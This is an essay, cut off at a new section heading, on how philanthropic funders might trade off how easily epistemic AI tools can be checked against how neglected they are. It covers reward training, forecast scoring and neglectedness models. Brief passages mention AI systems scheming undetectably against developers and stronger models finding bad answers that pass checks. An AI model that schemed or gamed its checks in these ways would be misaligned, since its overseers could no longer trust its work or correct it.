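# The trade-off between verifiability and neglectedness in choosing epistemic AI projects

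## Epistemic AI and the funder's choice

Epistemic AI means AI systems that help people form accurate beliefs and make better decisions. Suppose a funder has one million dollars to spend on it and must choose between two proposals. One team wants to build a forecasting system, which would put probabilities on questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Some of those questions resolve every month, so the funder can compare the probabilities with what happened. Another team wants to build a system that helps government officials weigh conflicting evidence, such as hospital figures that suggest an outbreak of a new disease and laboratory results that suggest there is none. Nobody knows how to score that system. The officials may like its advice, but they might like fluent bad advice just as much, and a decision that turns out well may have been lucky.

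Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, faced something close to this choice in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. It planned to award a total of $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Under "sound reasoning" it included fact-checkers, software that looks for errors in an argument, and tests of whether a model flatters its users. It was more confident about its vision for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though it said this view might well reverse.

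### What the term covers

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three examples of epistemic applications. Forecasting tools would help people anticipate new technologies and their strategic consequences. Tools for "collective epistemics" would check facts or rate other AI systems for truthfulness, so that society as a whole could better track which sources deserve trust. AI for philosophy would help people reflect on moral questions or work directly on hard philosophical problems. The worry is that humanity could make a catastrophic moral error without noticing.

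The wider catalogue in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes more modest tools. One flags persuasive but misleading sentences, another shows how reliable a speaker's past statements on a topic have been, and another prepares briefings for people about to make a decision. Epistemic AI also includes scenario planning. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness distinguishes forecasts, which describe what will probably happen, from scenarios, which explore what might happen and what would drive one outcome or another. The term excludes automated negotiation and treaty verification, which Forethought classifies under coordination. General-purpose chatbots are a borderline case because people often use them to find things out, but their makers also optimise them for many other purposes.

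### Why the order of arrival matters

AI companies will eventually build many of these tools without any grant, as Forethought acknowledges. It finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades, and for the most lucrative applications the gain might be a few weeks or months. It thinks many months or even years are possible where the profit is smaller or the product is harder to envision. The case for a grant therefore depends on counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier a capability arrives because of the grant, and on the idea that a small speed-up can change the order of events.

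An AI system that can design new viruses might arrive six months before a forecasting system good enough to warn that releasing the virus designer would probably end in disaster. The warning may then come too late. If the forecasting system arrived a year earlier, the people deciding whether to release the virus designer would have the warning in time. Changing the order in which the two systems arrive is likely only when AI is improving fast, because only then do systems built months apart differ greatly in power. A funder who expects slow progress therefore has much less reason to care about the order.

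Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes "understanding" the world, which includes forecasting, policy development and philosophy, from "building" new technologies, which includes coding, robotics and biological research. The essay favours advancing understanding ahead of building, but presents this as a suspicion rather than a confident view. It also acknowledges that building usually offers better feedback. A strategist, unlike an engineer testing a machine, may never find out whether their advice was right.

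Funding epistemic tools could also backfire by speeding up AI in general. Coefficient Giving considered that its grants might produce useful training data or encourage companies to chase benchmark scores, but judged in its request for proposals that the net effect was more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were modest. But a sum too small to speed up AI in general may also be too small to speed up an epistemic tool, unless the money goes where few others are spending.

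### How a language model learns

What a grant can speed up depends a good deal on how language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, acquire their skills. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model tries to predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal connections after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

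A model that has only been pretrained can reproduce many facts but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained model answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. A model that had gone through the later stages of training gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

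Part of that difference comes from human feedback. Developers first train the model on many examples of instructions with good responses. People then compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert regards the result as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and warns that the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, so optimising for it too much does harm. This gap between the reward and the objective is serious for an epistemic tool, because people can prefer an answer that is false.

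Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model being trained produces many answers, a program scores them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as the major new stage of training to emerge in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans.

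*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents the entire training process for a family of language models, gives one version of the arithmetic, and it is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the count is even. Four tests check the program: the list 5 should give 5; 3, 1, 2 should give 2; 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5; and 9, 1, 5, 3 should give 4. The model writes four programs. Each program's relative score is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes programs with positive relative scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. The reward can be all or nothing (1 for passing every test, otherwise 0), or it can give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

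| What the program does | Tests passed | Relative score, all or nothing | Relative score, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the median correctly | 4 of 4 | +0.75 | +0.375 |
| Returns the average of the whole list | 3 of 4 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Sorts the list, but takes the upper of the two middle numbers if the count is even | 2 of 4 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Returns the first number in the list | 1 of 4 | −0.25 | −0.375 |

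Developers can repeat the exercise on a huge scale because no person has to read the programs. The table also shows that what training encourages depends heavily on the check. With partial credit, training encourages the program that computes an average, even though it is wrong. Without the fourth test, that program would pass everything and get the same reward as the correct one. Ettinger and colleagues tried both kinds of reward for code. They also threw out groups in which every answer got the same reward, because the model can't learn anything from them.

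The method applies less widely than its success in coding might suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) restricts it to outputs that can be checked objectively, and notes that even then the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Olmo 3's training extended the method beyond such outputs. About four-fifths of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning data for its reasoning model concerned mathematics, code or instructions with checkable constraints. The rest were general conversation, for which another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, in some cases without a reference answer. Advice on conflicting evidence would mostly have to be scored this way too, so its quality would depend on which answers the judging model scores highly.

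A million dollars is not enough to train a language model from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their larger model, which is small by commercial standards, at about $2.75 million in chip time, and leading systems cost hundreds of millions. Either team in the opening example would start from a model someone else had trained and spend the grant on data, tests, software and staff.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

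Many philanthropic funders compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. This is especially common among funders close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and talent the problem receives now and is expected to receive later, relative to its importance.

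Multiplied together, they give a rough estimate of what an extra dollar achieves:

good per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

Neglectedness can outweigh the other factors. An extra $1 million raises the resources of a field that spends $10 million a year by 10 per cent, but raises those of a field that spends $1 billion a year by only 0.1 per cent. If solving either field's problem would do equal good, the richer field must be a hundred times as tractable for the money to achieve as much there.

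Verifiability, which is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check the quality of an answer, affects two of the three factors. It raises tractability because developers can train directly against the check, as with the median program, and can tell within days whether a new version beats the old one. The funder can also see early on that a project is failing and stop paying. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes part of the strength of coding agents to their easy access to ground truth, the fact or outcome against which an answer can be scored. It expects forecasting to have a similar advantage and conceptual research to lack it, since a clarification that satisfies the reader may not have clarified anything. In Forethought's view, most tools can become somewhat useful without this advantage by relying on the underlying model's general good sense, but the lack becomes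 a problem when a developer tries to make them excellent.

The same check may make a problem less neglected, because the check is as useful to a company as to a charity. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to improve their models largely by working on easy-to-measure tasks of clear economic importance. But an easily scored task that nobody will pay for could stay neglected for years, so a funder cannot judge neglectedness by verifiability alone.

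### Who else might do the work

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, depend on paying users and on investors who expect growth, so they have good reason to stop a model from inventing court cases. Coefficient Giving thinks they have much less reason to remove subtle errors and biases that do not hurt sales, and that they have an incentive to allow mild flattery because it often leaves users more satisfied. Start-ups need customers, and usually another round of investment, within a year or two. A forecasting start-up can show buyers its record, but one that sells help with conflicting evidence has to rely on its reputation or on how convincing its product feels. Either company may find that the next general-purpose model does its job better.

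Philanthropic funders have no customers and can pay for things that no market would. They still have to persuade donors, and themselves, that the money did some good, which is easier when they can cite a score. They can also change their minds quickly. Coefficient Giving decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund before it had finished reviewing the applications to its 2026 call, and warned that it would support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds. Smaller sources of money include the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on epistemic and coordination tools, and a new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, which will support forecasting among other fields.

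Governments could be the largest users of a tool for weighing evidence, and they have the money to commission one. Their officials answer to ministers, legislatures and voters, and are often punished more for a visible mistake than they are rewarded for good judgement. Forethought says a tool has to serve both the organisation and a particular person or group inside it, who must stake their reputation on the tool. In its 2024 essay, Forethought tentatively advises developers to improve such tools elsewhere first, because working with governments involves more friction.

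The funder with one million dollars has to consider all of these actors when choosing between the forecasting system and the evidence-weighing system. Progress on the forecasting system will show in the monthly scores, but a company might have built it anyway. Others are more likely to leave the evidence-weighing system alone, but nobody yet knows how to confirm that it has succeeded.

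## What makes an epistemic task easy or hard to verify

The difference between the funder's two proposals fits a pattern that the AI researcher Jason Wei described in July 2025. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

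Wei defines a verifiable task by five properties. Everyone agrees which answers are good (objective truth). A check takes a few seconds (speed), and many answers can be checked at once (scalability). The score closely tracks the answer's quality (low noise). The check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward). The median task has all five, though its check would be noisy without the fourth test.

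"Proportional" is a loose word here, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity, but the mechanism is clearer. When all five properties hold, each adjustment to the model during training carries a lot of information, and developers can make many adjustments. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them automatically and keeps improving them. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size, because a program can check any proposed arrangement immediately.

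Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, or standard tests, and that nearly all the popular ones had every property except continuous reward. Later events fit his prediction. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker says that most benchmarks now last only months before models score near the maximum. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) described the same trend in software engineering in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. But as Wei says, a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains many verifiable tasks that AI solved and very few unverifiable ones for comparison. The record is therefore good evidence that AI will solve tasks people can measure, but much weaker evidence that it will lag on other tasks.

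Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* with a slightly different list of conditions. He says a model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Wei's list omits the ability to start again, which matters a lot for advice. A health ministry cannot go through the same outbreak twice, once with a tool's advice and once without it, the way a coding model can retry the same problem.

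### Hard to do and hard to check

A task can be very difficult and still easy to verify. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of mathematical proofs, which are hard for language models to write but which a program called Lean can check once someone has put them into a formal language. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Checking can also be harder than doing the task. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but that finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He also notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, which is a problem for epistemic AI because much of its output is essays.

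A check can be much cheaper than the task and still cost too much to use for training. Suppose an expert charges $100 to spend an hour grading a policy brief that took a week to write. A developer who wants to train on 10,000 policy questions, with eight attempts at each, needs 80,000 grades, which would cost $8 million. A funder who only wants to know whether the finished tool beats the old one might need 200 grades, at a cost of $20,000. So a funder can sometimes afford to find out whether a tool works even when training against the same check is too expensive. Wei's five properties describe what training requires, which is much more than a funder needs to decide whether to renew a grant.

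### Why some answers resist checking

People use "hard to verify" for several different problems. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI on realistic tasks, divides fuzzy tasks into those with an unclear goal and those with a clear goal but no easy way to tell whether it was met. This distinction is useful, but a funder needs a finer one, because money fixes only some of these problems.

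Some checks are difficult only because they are expensive. For example, an expert may have to repeat the whole search to find out whether a review of drug trials missed an important one. A larger budget would pay for more of these checks, and a cheaper grader would allow more still.

Other checks are slow because they require waiting for events, and extra money does not shorten the wait. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be much easier to judge in six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed.

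A task is harder to verify when luck plays a large part in the outcome. Suppose good advice raises the chance that a decision turns out well from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Over ten decisions, officials who follow it would see five or fewer successes 37 per cent of the time, and could easily conclude that the advice was worthless. Over a hundred decisions, the chance of seeing fifty or fewer successes falls to about 3 per cent, but few ministries face that many comparable decisions in a decade.

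Experts sometimes disagree even when they have plenty of evidence. Economists have argued for decades about how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys. The question has an answer, and the two sides might even agree on an experiment that would settle it if anyone could run it. Until then, a tool's score depends on which economists grade it. *LLM verification* (2025) contrasts economics with mathematics and machine learning, where an unqualified outsider who makes a breakthrough can verify it. Readers who can't check a result this way tend to rely on the author's reputation.

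The hardest tasks to verify have no agreed test. Suppose a tool proposes a new definition of manipulation by chatbots. One philosopher praises the definition because it counts flattery as manipulation, and another rejects it for the same reason. They may agree on every fact about what the chatbot did and how people reacted but disagree about what the definition should do, so an experiment would not settle the dispute. Hiring fifty more philosophers would give a more precise average of philosophers' opinions, but it would not verify the definition.

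Wei did not apply his properties to epistemic work. A rough attempt for five tasks looks like this:

| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that resolves next month | Yes | Weeks, then instant | Yes | Only over many questions | Yes |
| Forecast for 2040 | Yes, but unknown until then | More than 13 years | Not before 2040 | Only over many questions | Not before 2040 |
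| Literature synthesis | Yes for citations, often disputed for weighting | Seconds to days | Mostly for citations | Good for citations, poor for weighting | Partly |
| Advice on strategy | Rarely | Months to years | No | Poor, because luck matters | Rarely |
| Conceptual clarification | No | Readers react in minutes, but may be wrong | Only for collecting opinions | Unknown | Only as a ranking of preferences |

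Taken literally, Wei's speed criterion requires that an answer can be checked within seconds, so even a forecast of next month's events fails it. Developers can instead use questions that have already resolved, as long as the model does not know the answers.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *p* be the forecast probability and let *o* be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

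Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the average score of a forecast *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

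The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging can only worsen the average score.

That holds on average, but a single question can easily mislead. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent, and a careful forecaster says 70 per cent while an overconfident one says 90 per cent. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09, whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time. Over ten independent questions like this, the overconfident forecaster scores better 15 per cent of the time, and over a hundred, only about 1 per cent. The formula would be of little use to the funder without a steady supply of questions.

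Now suppose the question is whether most new cars sold in 2040 will be able to drive themselves. One version of a model gives a probability of 70 per cent and another gives 20 per cent. The formula still applies, but *o* is not yet known. If the answer turns out to be yes, the 70 per cent forecast will score 0.09 and the 20 per cent forecast 0.64. If it is no, they will score 0.49 and 0.04. The developer can't tell today which version to reward, and will have replaced both many times by 2040.

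A developer could score forecasts against an expert panel's estimate instead of the outcome. If the panel says 40 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent gets a perfect score of zero. Training would push the model to agree with the panel, even where the panel is wrong.

A probability estimate is hard to verify when the outcome may never be known. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how AI systems might help estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming (roughly, secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate). The essay says this estimate should be calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 per cent confidence should be right about nine times in ten. But calibration is hard to check here because there are few generations of AI to test it on, and a system that schemed successfully might look just like one that did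 not scheme.

### The parts of a synthesis

Synthesis, which means combining many sources into one well-weighted conclusion, consists of several jobs, some easier to verify than others. Suppose a tool reviews the research on whether banning phones in schools improves exam results. A reader can check that a cited page exists by clicking the link. Checking whether a study reports the figure that the tool attributes to it takes longer. *LLM’s Verification Problem* points out that checking a figure from a PDF can be as much work as finding it, and that using another AI as the checker can be circular. Omissions are even harder to detect. A list of studies compiled by experts would reveal some, but only where the experts know about the missing study.

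The main difficulty is deciding how to weight the studies. Suppose the tool finds ten small studies of 100 pupils each, in which results rose by 5 points, and one trial of 4,000 pupils, in which they did not change. Counting the studies gives ten to one in favour of the ban. Weighting them by the number of pupils gives an average gain of 1 point, because (1,000 × 5 + 4,000 × 0) ÷ 5,000 = 1. A reviewer who suspects that journals published the small studies only because they found an effect might conclude that the ban does nothing.

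All three can cite all eleven studies perfectly. If the reward covers only citations, they get the same reward, so training cannot favour any one conclusion over the others, as with the groups of answers that Ettinger and colleagues threw out.

Weighting can be partly checked. Most statisticians would reject the synthesis that merely counts studies, and a new trial of 20,000 pupils could later show whether 1 point or zero was closer to the truth. But some questions can't be tested with a trial. For example, nobody can rerun a past crisis to find out whether sanctions prevented a war.

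Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides the judgment of AI researchers in a similar way. Researchers have to guess which results from small experiments will hold up at full scale, and they find out when they run the large experiment. They also have to guess whether what they measure corresponds to what they want, and they get much poorer feedback on that. Bodkin's forecasting model assumes that AI improves six times as fast at the first kind of guess as at the second, and it predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, the predicted date is June 2027. Bodkin assumed the sixfold gap rather than measuring it, so the dates deserve little weight, but the 20-month difference shows how much the forecast depends on a skill that is hard to measure.

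### Whether verifiability can change

Wei treats verifiability as something that can be improved, since work done in advance can make every later check easier. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets a programmer check someone else's code without reading it. Such work may help only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a grader with a list of famous ones would still have to look up an obscure player. *LLM verification* suggests that AI may turn out to be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, which could make good work in economics easier to recognise.

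Checks can also become less reliable as models get stronger, because stronger models are better at finding bad answers that pass. A comment on *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper about rewards for coding agents, argues that developers therefore have to keep improving their checks alongside their models.

A small experiment from 2026 suggests that how easy a task is to verify also depends on the quality of the attempts. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at one research task, which was to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of the image. Two debaters then take turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argues for the true digit and the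 other for a false one, and once six pixels are visible the judge picks a winner. The debaters choose their pixels with a search program that tries many possible continuations of the game.

Each attempt was scored by how many of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction it met. GPT-3 quickly lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could define a digit classifier, but either failed to train it on so few pixels or made other basic mistakes, such as having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo often left empty placeholders in place of the difficult code. o1 was the first to implement a real search and debate, in one of three attempts.

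GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. One error, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, made the liar choose pixels that helped its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only on whether the reproduction was correct, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements that attempts met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The author argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a check could hardly have told them apart. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. The author infers that the obstacle had been the quality of the attempts rather than the task, and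 suspects that something similar may be true of work that people now call hard to verify, such as coming up with research ideas.

One example shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is also a good reason to give partial credit when testing a tool that still fails overall. The author could write the 14 requirements because Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already published the experiment, which provided a correct answer to compare with. A new research idea has no such answer. The task was also mostly code, which companies train their models on heavily, and later models may have seen more discussion of the 2018 paper during training. Even in software, a list of requirements can miss what matters. The essay cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that many code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests were not good enough for the software projects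 to accept.

The author's inference is most plausible for tasks where an expert would recognise a good answer. The review of school phone bans may be such a task. An expert could require the review to give the large trial more weight than the small studies and to consider whether journals had left negative results unpublished, then count how many such requirements each new model's review meets. Better attempts do not help in the same way with the forecast for 2040, because a careful forecast and a careless one can give the same probability, and improving the model does not let anyone learn the outcome sooner.

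## What neglectedness means when AI is improving fast

A funder who knows how hard a tool would be to check still has to find out whether someone else would build it anyway. Effective altruists usually start from neglectedness. Their standard guide to measuring it is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

A problem can be less neglected than it seems, because people can work on it without naming it as their goal. Little money goes directly to preventing ageing, but as 80,000 Hours points out, most of the progress probably comes from biomedical researchers who are studying something else. Similarly, an engineer who reduces the number of false statements a chatbot makes is contributing to epistemic AI, whatever their job title. A funder who counted only organisations that describe their work as epistemic would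 miss this effort.

Profitability doesn't settle whether work is neglected. Mass immunisation of children offers investors little, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours doubts that it is a top opportunity for new donors. Profitable work can also go undone for a while. Forethought argues that money and talent are flowing into AI because there are more good opportunities than people to take them, which leaves some room to speed up almost any application.

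Even in a neglected field, a project may not depend on any one funder. Suppose only two foundations are interested in a million-dollar tool for weighing evidence, and either would pay for it alone. If the first foundation pays, the effect of its grant is whatever the second does with the million dollars it saves. This is why 80,000 Hours asks separately how likely it is that someone else will step in.

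### Diminishing returns

The usual reason for preferring neglected problems is that people take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more exact version called the law of logarithmic returns. Under this law, each doubling of total resources in a field with many different problems produces about the same benefit.

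The rule follows from how difficulty varies. Suppose a field contains thirty equally valuable problems: ten that cost about $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $100,000 and ten that cost about $1 million. If people start with the easiest, the first ten cost $100,000 in total, the next ten $1 million and the last ten $10 million. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before for the same benefit.

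Now suppose every doubling of spending solves another 5 per cent of a field's problem. Then

percentage solved by a grant = 5 × log₂(1 + grant ÷ money already spent)

A grant of $1 million solves about 0.69 per cent of the problem if the field has already spent $10 million, 0.072 per cent if it has spent $100 million, and 0.0072 per cent if it has spent $1 billion.

People rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field in which they can't tell and divide their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. After 1,000 units of effort, an extra unit achieved about a quarter as much as it had after 200 units. The logarithmic rule predicts a fifth, so it is fairly accurate even when people don't start with the easiest problems.

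The rule works less well for a young field such as epistemic AI. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can break down near the beginning of a field, and he excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. One practical reason for the early problem, given in *A cause can be too neglected*, is that the first money has to cover set-up costs. The first grant for an evidence-weighing tool might go mostly on recruiting a team and persuading a ministry to take part, and only later grants would improve the tool. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, adds that some problems yield almost nothing until the work is finished, as with a vaccine, which protects nobody when it is 90 per cent developed. The essay considers diminishing returns largely irrelevant to such problems, because someone has to pay for the hard parts as well as the easy ones.

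*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that even where returns diminish, a more neglected cause need not be a better place for the next dollar. Diminishing returns mean that each extra dollar does less good than the last within a field, but they don't determine which of two fields offers the better return. Suppose each doubling of total funding solves 5 per cent of the problem in a field that has received $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent in a field that has received $10 million. If the two problems are equally important, an extra $1 million does about five times as much good in the more crowded field.

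### When a field is empty for a good reason

The main objection to using neglectedness as a guide is that a field may be empty because nothing there works. Ageing, for example, causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think that is very hard. 80,000 Hours accepts the objection and says neglectedness is a good sign only when others are staying away for bad reasons, such as not valuing the outcome. It thinks society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations, and that people who value them can therefore achieve much more.

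A tool for weighing conflicting evidence could be neglected for either of two reasons. Companies may avoid building it because they cannot prove its quality to buyers, so even a tool that works well might find no investor. Or they may avoid it because developers have no good way to improve it, in which case a charity would fail too. Either reason could explain why so few teams work in the field. Asking people who tried and gave up would be an inexpensive way to start finding out which reason applies.

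*Against neglectedness* also observes that an entrepreneur would hardly treat heavy investment in a field as a reason to stay out. That is true, but an entrepreneur who takes a customer from a rival keeps the revenue, while a philanthropist who pays for a tool that a rival was about to release adds very little. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that when many investors back a type of tool, their money is evidence that it can be built, because they probably think it can.

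### Counting the months

The logarithmic rule suits problems that stay unsolved until someone spends enough on them. For AI tools that will probably arrive whoever pays, counterfactual speed-up is a better measure than the amount of money in the field:

value of a grant = months brought forward × extra benefit per month

The extra benefit is the difference between what people have with the grant and what they would have had in the same month without it.

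Suppose a $1 million grant delivers an evidence-weighing tool to health officials in January 2028 instead of January 2029, and the tool is worth $200,000 a month to the public. If the officials would have had no substitute during that year, the grant is worth $2.4 million. But if a company releases a general-purpose model in March 2028 that does the job just as well, and would have done so without the grant, the officials benefit for only two months and the grant is worth $400,000, less than half its cost. If the model is only 70 per cent as useful as the tool, the grant also adds $60,000 in each of the other ten months, which brings the total to $1 million, and the funder breaks even. The grant's value depends at least as much on the quality of the best substitute as on how fast the grantee works.

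Funders outside AI already reason this way. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews the charity evaluator's support for a malaria vaccine pilot in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell had expected the money to speed up preparations for a wider rollout by one year, so that more children would get the vaccine. It says it would make the grants again, though with important caveats about its confidence. Health workers can count vaccine doses, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants. A funder of AI tools has the same problem and also has to guess at the plans of companies that keep them secret.

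How long a lead lasts can matter more than how large it is. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates the value of raising growth in US income per person from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent for a single year. The average American would be about $90 richer, or $30.6 billion across the country. Because later growth builds on the higher level, that $90 recurs every year, and over 25 years the total reaches $765 billion. If the increase lasted only one year, the total would be 96 per cent smaller. Clancy has good reason to assume that it lasts, since new technologies build on older ones. A software tool that a rival soon overtakes produces no such lasting gain, unless people have built something on it by then.

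### What shortens the lead

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describe four ways in which a speed-up can shrink or vanish.

Companies may have taken the best opportunities before the funder arrives, which leaves little to speed up. Forethought recommends looking for applications that the market rewards poorly. This is sensible, but the market also rewards tools poorly when they do not work, so an application may be neglected for that reason.

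Private investors may also withdraw when philanthropists enter a field. Suppose a start-up is about to raise $700,000 to build a fact-checker when a foundation gives a charity $1 million to build a free one. If the investors back out, total spending on fact-checkers rises by only $300,000. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that the charity keeps its lead in the meantime. Grants can also attract investment, since a successful demonstration may show investors that the tool is worth building. For a funder with that aim, a company copying the grantee's product is a success, even though it ends the grantee's lead.

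Later automation can make today's work cheap to repeat. If experts charge $500,000 to label errors in 5,000 arguments, and in 2028 an AI system can label them equally well for $5,000, a grant for the expert labels buys only the use of them until 2028. Forethought suggests choosing work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human participants or experiments on living things. For other work, Forethought says in its main essay that waiting for the price to fall can be better. The exception is work that people need before then.

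New models may also make the work irrelevant. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. It advises aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and preferring general resources such as good datasets to software that compensates for one particular model's weaknesses. Such software can still be worth paying for if it helps during a critical period or speeds up the collection of data that later models can use.

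These replies often depend on timing, because a lead of a few months can be very valuable if an important decision falls within it, as with the warning about the virus designer. Suppose the officials' tool is useful only for one decision about an outbreak, which is equally likely to come in any month of the next two years. A two-month lead has a one in twelve chance of covering that decision, which may be enough to justify funding the tool if millions of lives are at stake. But a funder could justify almost any grant by imagining a crucial moment, so the argument is much stronger when the funder can say in advance which decision the tool is for and roughly when someone will make it.

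### Finnveden's test of durability

In Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden proposed a way to choose projects whose benefits would last. He advises against working on anything that more computing power will solve by default. This follows from the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge. He also advises against working on anything that industry has a strong incentive to do better, such as making AI agents that can work on long tasks.

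A forecasting system that follows a fixed series of steps written by experts does badly on this test. Finnveden expects future systems to move flexibly between different kinds of reasoning, so careful work on the steps will probably not stay useful. He thinks experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify do pass. He also thinks software that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them passes, because more computation would produce more questions to train on.

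He also recommends research on training models on text in chronological order. A model that had read nothing written after 2020 could make forecasts about 2023, and researchers could score them immediately. But a company has to choose the order of the text before it begins an expensive training run, and it will want evidence from smaller trials that the method doesn't make the model worse. Those trials therefore have to happen early, and a modest grant could help fund them.

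A project that passes the test may still be neglected only briefly. Finnveden worried in 2024 that models were not quite good enough to make question-writing easy. Once they are, many other people can write questions easily too, and much of the remaining advantage comes from having started sooner. The test is about how long a project's benefits last, but someone else might have produced the same lasting benefits a month later, so a funder also needs to estimate how soon others would do the work.

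Finnveden acknowledges that short-lived projects have some value. People who work on them learn skills they can apply to the next model, and an impressive demonstration may persuade AI companies or governments to invest, even if its methods are useless a year later. He is only somewhat enthusiastic about such demonstrations, because he does not know whether they change minds or whether people mostly judge AI by its general abilities.

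### When AI does the development work

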